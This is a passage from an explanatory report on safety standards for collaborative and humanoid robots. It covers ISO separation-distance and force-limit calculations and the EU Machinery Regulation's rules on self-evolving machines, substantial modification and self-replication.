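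Suresh and colleagues explain that the matching US standard, R15.06, dates from 1982 and has followed ISO 10218 since 2012. Its 2025 edition adopts the new ISO text. A separate US standard, R15.08, covers industrial mobile robots. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

ISO 10218 now recognises three ways for people and robots to work together: hand guiding, keeping a distance and limiting contact force.

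### Keeping a safe distance

A robot that keeps its distance must stop before a person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that ISO has since merged into ISO 10218, calculates the protective separation distance as:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- **S_h:** how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes
- **S_r:** how far the robot moves before it starts braking
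- **S_s:** the robot's braking distance
- **C:** how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor before it detects the person
- **Z_d and Z_r:** possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot

Take the arm that fitted itself with a heavier gripper. With its old gripper it moved at 1 metre a second, reacted in 0.1 seconds, and then took 0.2 seconds and 0.10 metres to stop. If the person approaches at 1.6 metres a second, the specification's usual assumption for walking, and the last three terms add up to 0.92 metres:

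- Person: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.48 metres
- Robot before braking: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres
- Braking: 0.10 metres
- Reach and measurement errors: 0.92 metres
- Total: 1.60 metres

With the heavier gripper, braking takes 0.28 seconds and 0.14 metres, so the total rises to 1.77 metres. The new gripper is also 8 centimetres longer. If the software still used the old measurements, the arm would start braking about 25 centimetres too late.

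The walking speed is another weak point, because someone running at 3 metres a second would cover 0.90 metres instead of 0.48 while the original arm stopped.

### How hard a robot may hit someone

A robot that limits its force may touch people, and ISO/TS 15066 sets the limits for each part of the body. The robot may press on a trapped hand or chest with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, but on a face with only 65 newtons. The limit for the hand and chest doubles to 280 newtons for a brief impact that leaves the person free to move away.

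A simple model turns the force limit into a speed limit:

v = F ÷ √(μk)

Here F is the permitted force and k is the stiffness of the body part. The reduced mass, μ, is the product of the masses of the robot and the body part divided by their sum. For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. An arm that acts like a 10-kilogram mass could then move at up to 0.63 metres per second. The heavier gripper raises the arm's mass to 14 kilograms and lowers the limit to 0.55 metres per second.

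The arm may have to move even more slowly if its gripper has narrow edges, because the specification also limits pressure. A force of 140 newtons on a tenth of a square centimetre produces 1,400 newtons per square centimetre, several times the limit for a hand.

The pressure limits come from a single study at the University of Mainz in Germany, which measured how much pressure it took to cause pain at 29 points on the body in 100 healthy adults. Pain usually starts before injury, so these limits are fairly cautious for similar adults, but they are less reliable for children or frail people.

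Hamrikova and colleagues describe tests of more dangerous contacts at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Researchers used a lightweight robot arm with tools such as a screwdriver, a knife and a needle on animal tissue and artificial skin. They also tested some contacts with a human arm under controlled conditions. Without collision detection, the tools cut or punctured soft tissue deeply. When the robot detected the force and stopped, contact forces were much lower and the researchers saw no injuries.

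DLR's tests show that detection can prevent serious wounds, but DLR still concluded that robots working close to people should not carry tools with sharp edges. The tests don't show whether detection will work after a robot has repaired its own sensors or changed its tool.

Force limiting may not prevent injury. A robot broke a seven-year-old's finger during a game at a chess tournament in Moscow. According to Hamrikova and colleagues, the supplier said the robot had a force-limiting mode and should have stopped on contact. They attribute the accident to an inadequate risk assessment, a rigid gripper and the lack of sensors to detect people. The designers had also not allowed for a child's unpredictable movements.

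### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A two-legged robot may fall over if someone cuts its power. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second, more than ten times the chest speed limit in the example above. It might be safer for the robot to kneel or sit before switching off its motors, if it still has enough power and working joints.

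According to BSI, the British standards body, existing ISO standards leave a gap for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill this gap for both legged and wheeled robots, but it is still a committee draft. A second part will cover how companies install and use these robots.

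Work on the standard began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a robot component supplier that takes part in the work. At full capacity, UBTech's factory in Liuzhou could make more than 15,000 humanoids between its opening and mid-2028, when the standard is due. DIN, the German standards body, lists work on a European version as having begun in January 2026.

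The draft also leaves out many of the dangerous settings where robots would be most useful, including those with hazards from nuclear environments, ionising radiation, underground use, explosive atmospheres or loads such as molten metal. It does not cover robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. A company could use it for a humanoid that carries boxes in a warehouse but would need other safety requirements for one that repairs a reactor.

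### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive written on the assumption that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement.

The Regulation has requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Before selling such a machine, the manufacturer must assess hazards that could arise as its behaviour evolves in the way the manufacturer intends. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct the machine to keep it safe. The machine must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if this could create a hazardous situation.

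That last requirement would allow a robot to learn a more efficient grip but not to disable its own speed limit. A changed gait is harder to judge, because it could help a damaged robot get out of a reactor but could also make the robot more likely to fall on someone. The manufacturer would have to decide in advance which changes were safe, or keep the robot away from people until somebody had checked the change.

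Manufacturers must also ensure that machines keep a log of safety software versions for five years, and that self-evolving machines keep data on safety-related software decisions for one year. These records could show when a robot's software changed, but not necessarily that the robot took a worn brake from another machine.

The Regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself only if this does not create a hazard. After a normal stop, a machine must cut power to its motors unless it keeps the power on for operational reasons and monitors the stop. This exception would allow a humanoid to remain standing.

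### When an outside body must check the machine

Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, but for certain high-risk types the European Union requires them to involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. These types include safety components and built-in safety systems that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour.

For example, a camera that keeps learning to recognise people and stops a robot when it detects one would need an outside assessment. A controller that learns to walk after losing a leg might not need one unless it also performed a safety function, even though the new gait could affect the robot's stability and stopping distance. The requirement therefore depends on the software's intended function rather than on all the hazards it could create.

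The Regulation doesn't give a technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour", as the testing and certification company Intertek points out in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* (2025). Intertek argues that the term may include a model trained before sale if it adapts during operation. This broad reading would bring more machines under outside assessment, which could mean more work for certification companies.

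The European Commission's guide to the Regulation could help settle the question, although it will not be legally binding. In November 2026, the Commission released four chapters, including one on control systems and protection against tampering. The chapter on AI safety functions still lacked full approval from its editors, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

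### What later amendments changed

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, machines with high-risk AI will no longer have to meet most of the AI Act's requirements directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will include monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, which would be particularly useful for machines that keep changing.

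The amendment did not change the Machinery Regulation's requirements on self-evolving behaviour, third-party assessment or substantial modification. Earlier changes, listed in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, corrected dates and added emergency procedures. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks in Europe, cautions in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the practical effect of the AI changes will depend on the Commission's detailed requirements.

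### Who is responsible for an altered machine?

Under the Regulation, somebody who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the whole machine. If the machine belongs to a larger assembly and the change affects only that machine's safety, the duties do not extend to the rest of the assembly. A modification is substantial only if it meets all these conditions:

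- It happens after the machine goes on sale or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The definition covers both physical and digital changes. A person who modifies a machine at home for their own use does not become its manufacturer, but a company that modifies one for its factory does.

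A robot cannot be the manufacturer, because only a person or an organisation can hold that role. This table applies the wording to several cases, none of which a court appears to have decided:

| What happens | Who is probably responsible as manufacturer |
|---|---|
| A robot fits an identical spare part | The original manufacturer |
| A robot fits a heavier gripper that the manufacturer planned for | The original manufacturer |
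| A company fits an unplanned gripper and has to change the safety controls to add a scanner | The company that made the change |
| A robot makes an unplanned change that requires the same new safeguards | Unclear, though the company operating the robot is a likely candidate |
| A company's robots build another robot for its own factory | The company |

A manufacturer might try to avoid the unclear case by describing almost any self-repair as planned, but it would then have to assess the hazards of all those repairs before selling the robot. Planning for only a few repairs would make the assessment easier, but the robot would need a safeguard to prevent it from making others. Without that safeguard, the company using the robot could become responsible for a change that nobody there had chosen.

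### Is self-replication legal?

No binding rule appears to prohibit, license or limit physical self-replication as such. The Foresight Guidelines cover it, but they are voluntary. In the EU, a company whose robots built more robots would have to meet the same requirements for each copy as for any other machine. These include a conformity assessment and a CE marking, which shows that the machine meets EU requirements.

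These rules would make someone responsible for each copy but would not limit how many copies are made. An approved design can cover a whole production series, so a company could legally make a million copies if they all met the requirements. Regulators could control the number by requiring a separate licence for each generation or batch, but the Machinery Regulation does not require one.

The European Union exempts machinery specially designed for temporary use in research laboratories from these requirements. This exemption probably covers the modular robots that scientists have used to demonstrate self-copying. 3D printers are not exempt. Someone who printed and assembled another printer for their own use could count as its manufacturer, because the exemption for home users covers modifications but not new machines.

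A factory on the Moon would be outside the EU market. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty sets no limit on copying, but it requires governments to authorise and continually supervise private activities in space, so a country could refuse permission for a self-copying factory or limit its size.

### Enforcement and the dispute over new rules

OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. It can apply its rules on lockout and machine guards, or employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. Lockout is regularly among OSHA's ten most cited standards, but those citations cover all kinds of machinery, so they don't show how well the agency enforces the standard for robots. Accident reports suggest that some employers do not follow existing rules. The causes Hamrikova and colleagues list for the 77 severe US robot accidents include easily bypassed guards and lockout failures.

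The Machinery Regulation has not been enforced yet because it does not apply until January. Each EU country sets its own penalties, which may include criminal penalties for serious violations. Authorities can request source code when they need it to check safety, and manufacturers must fix, withdraw or recall machines that don't comply. To use these powers, authorities must be able to identify the machine and the responsible company, which could be difficult if robots exchange parts or build unrecorded copies.

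Supporters of the Regulation expect it to help industry as well as workers. EUbusiness, an EU news site, reports that digital manuals and other simplifications could save companies up to 16.6 billion euros a year. These projected savings come from reducing paperwork rather than from preventing injuries. The site also lists clearer rules on modified machines and stronger powers to act against unsafe products as benefits.

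A separate EU proposal, Omnibus IV, would make electronic declarations of conformity compulsory. FEM, which represents European makers of materials-handling equipment, complains in *Machinery sector only industry excluded from transition period in Omnibus IV* that other industries would get two years to adapt while machinery makers would get none. The EU Publications Office's *Omnibus IV Proposal for a Regulation* lists a final compromise text.

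The objection is reasonable for paperwork, since delaying it would not make robots more dangerous. It is weaker for the requirements on machines that change themselves, because companies already sell robots with learned controllers. Manufacturers still need the missing guidance on AI safety functions, but they could meanwhile limit a robot to changes they had already tested.
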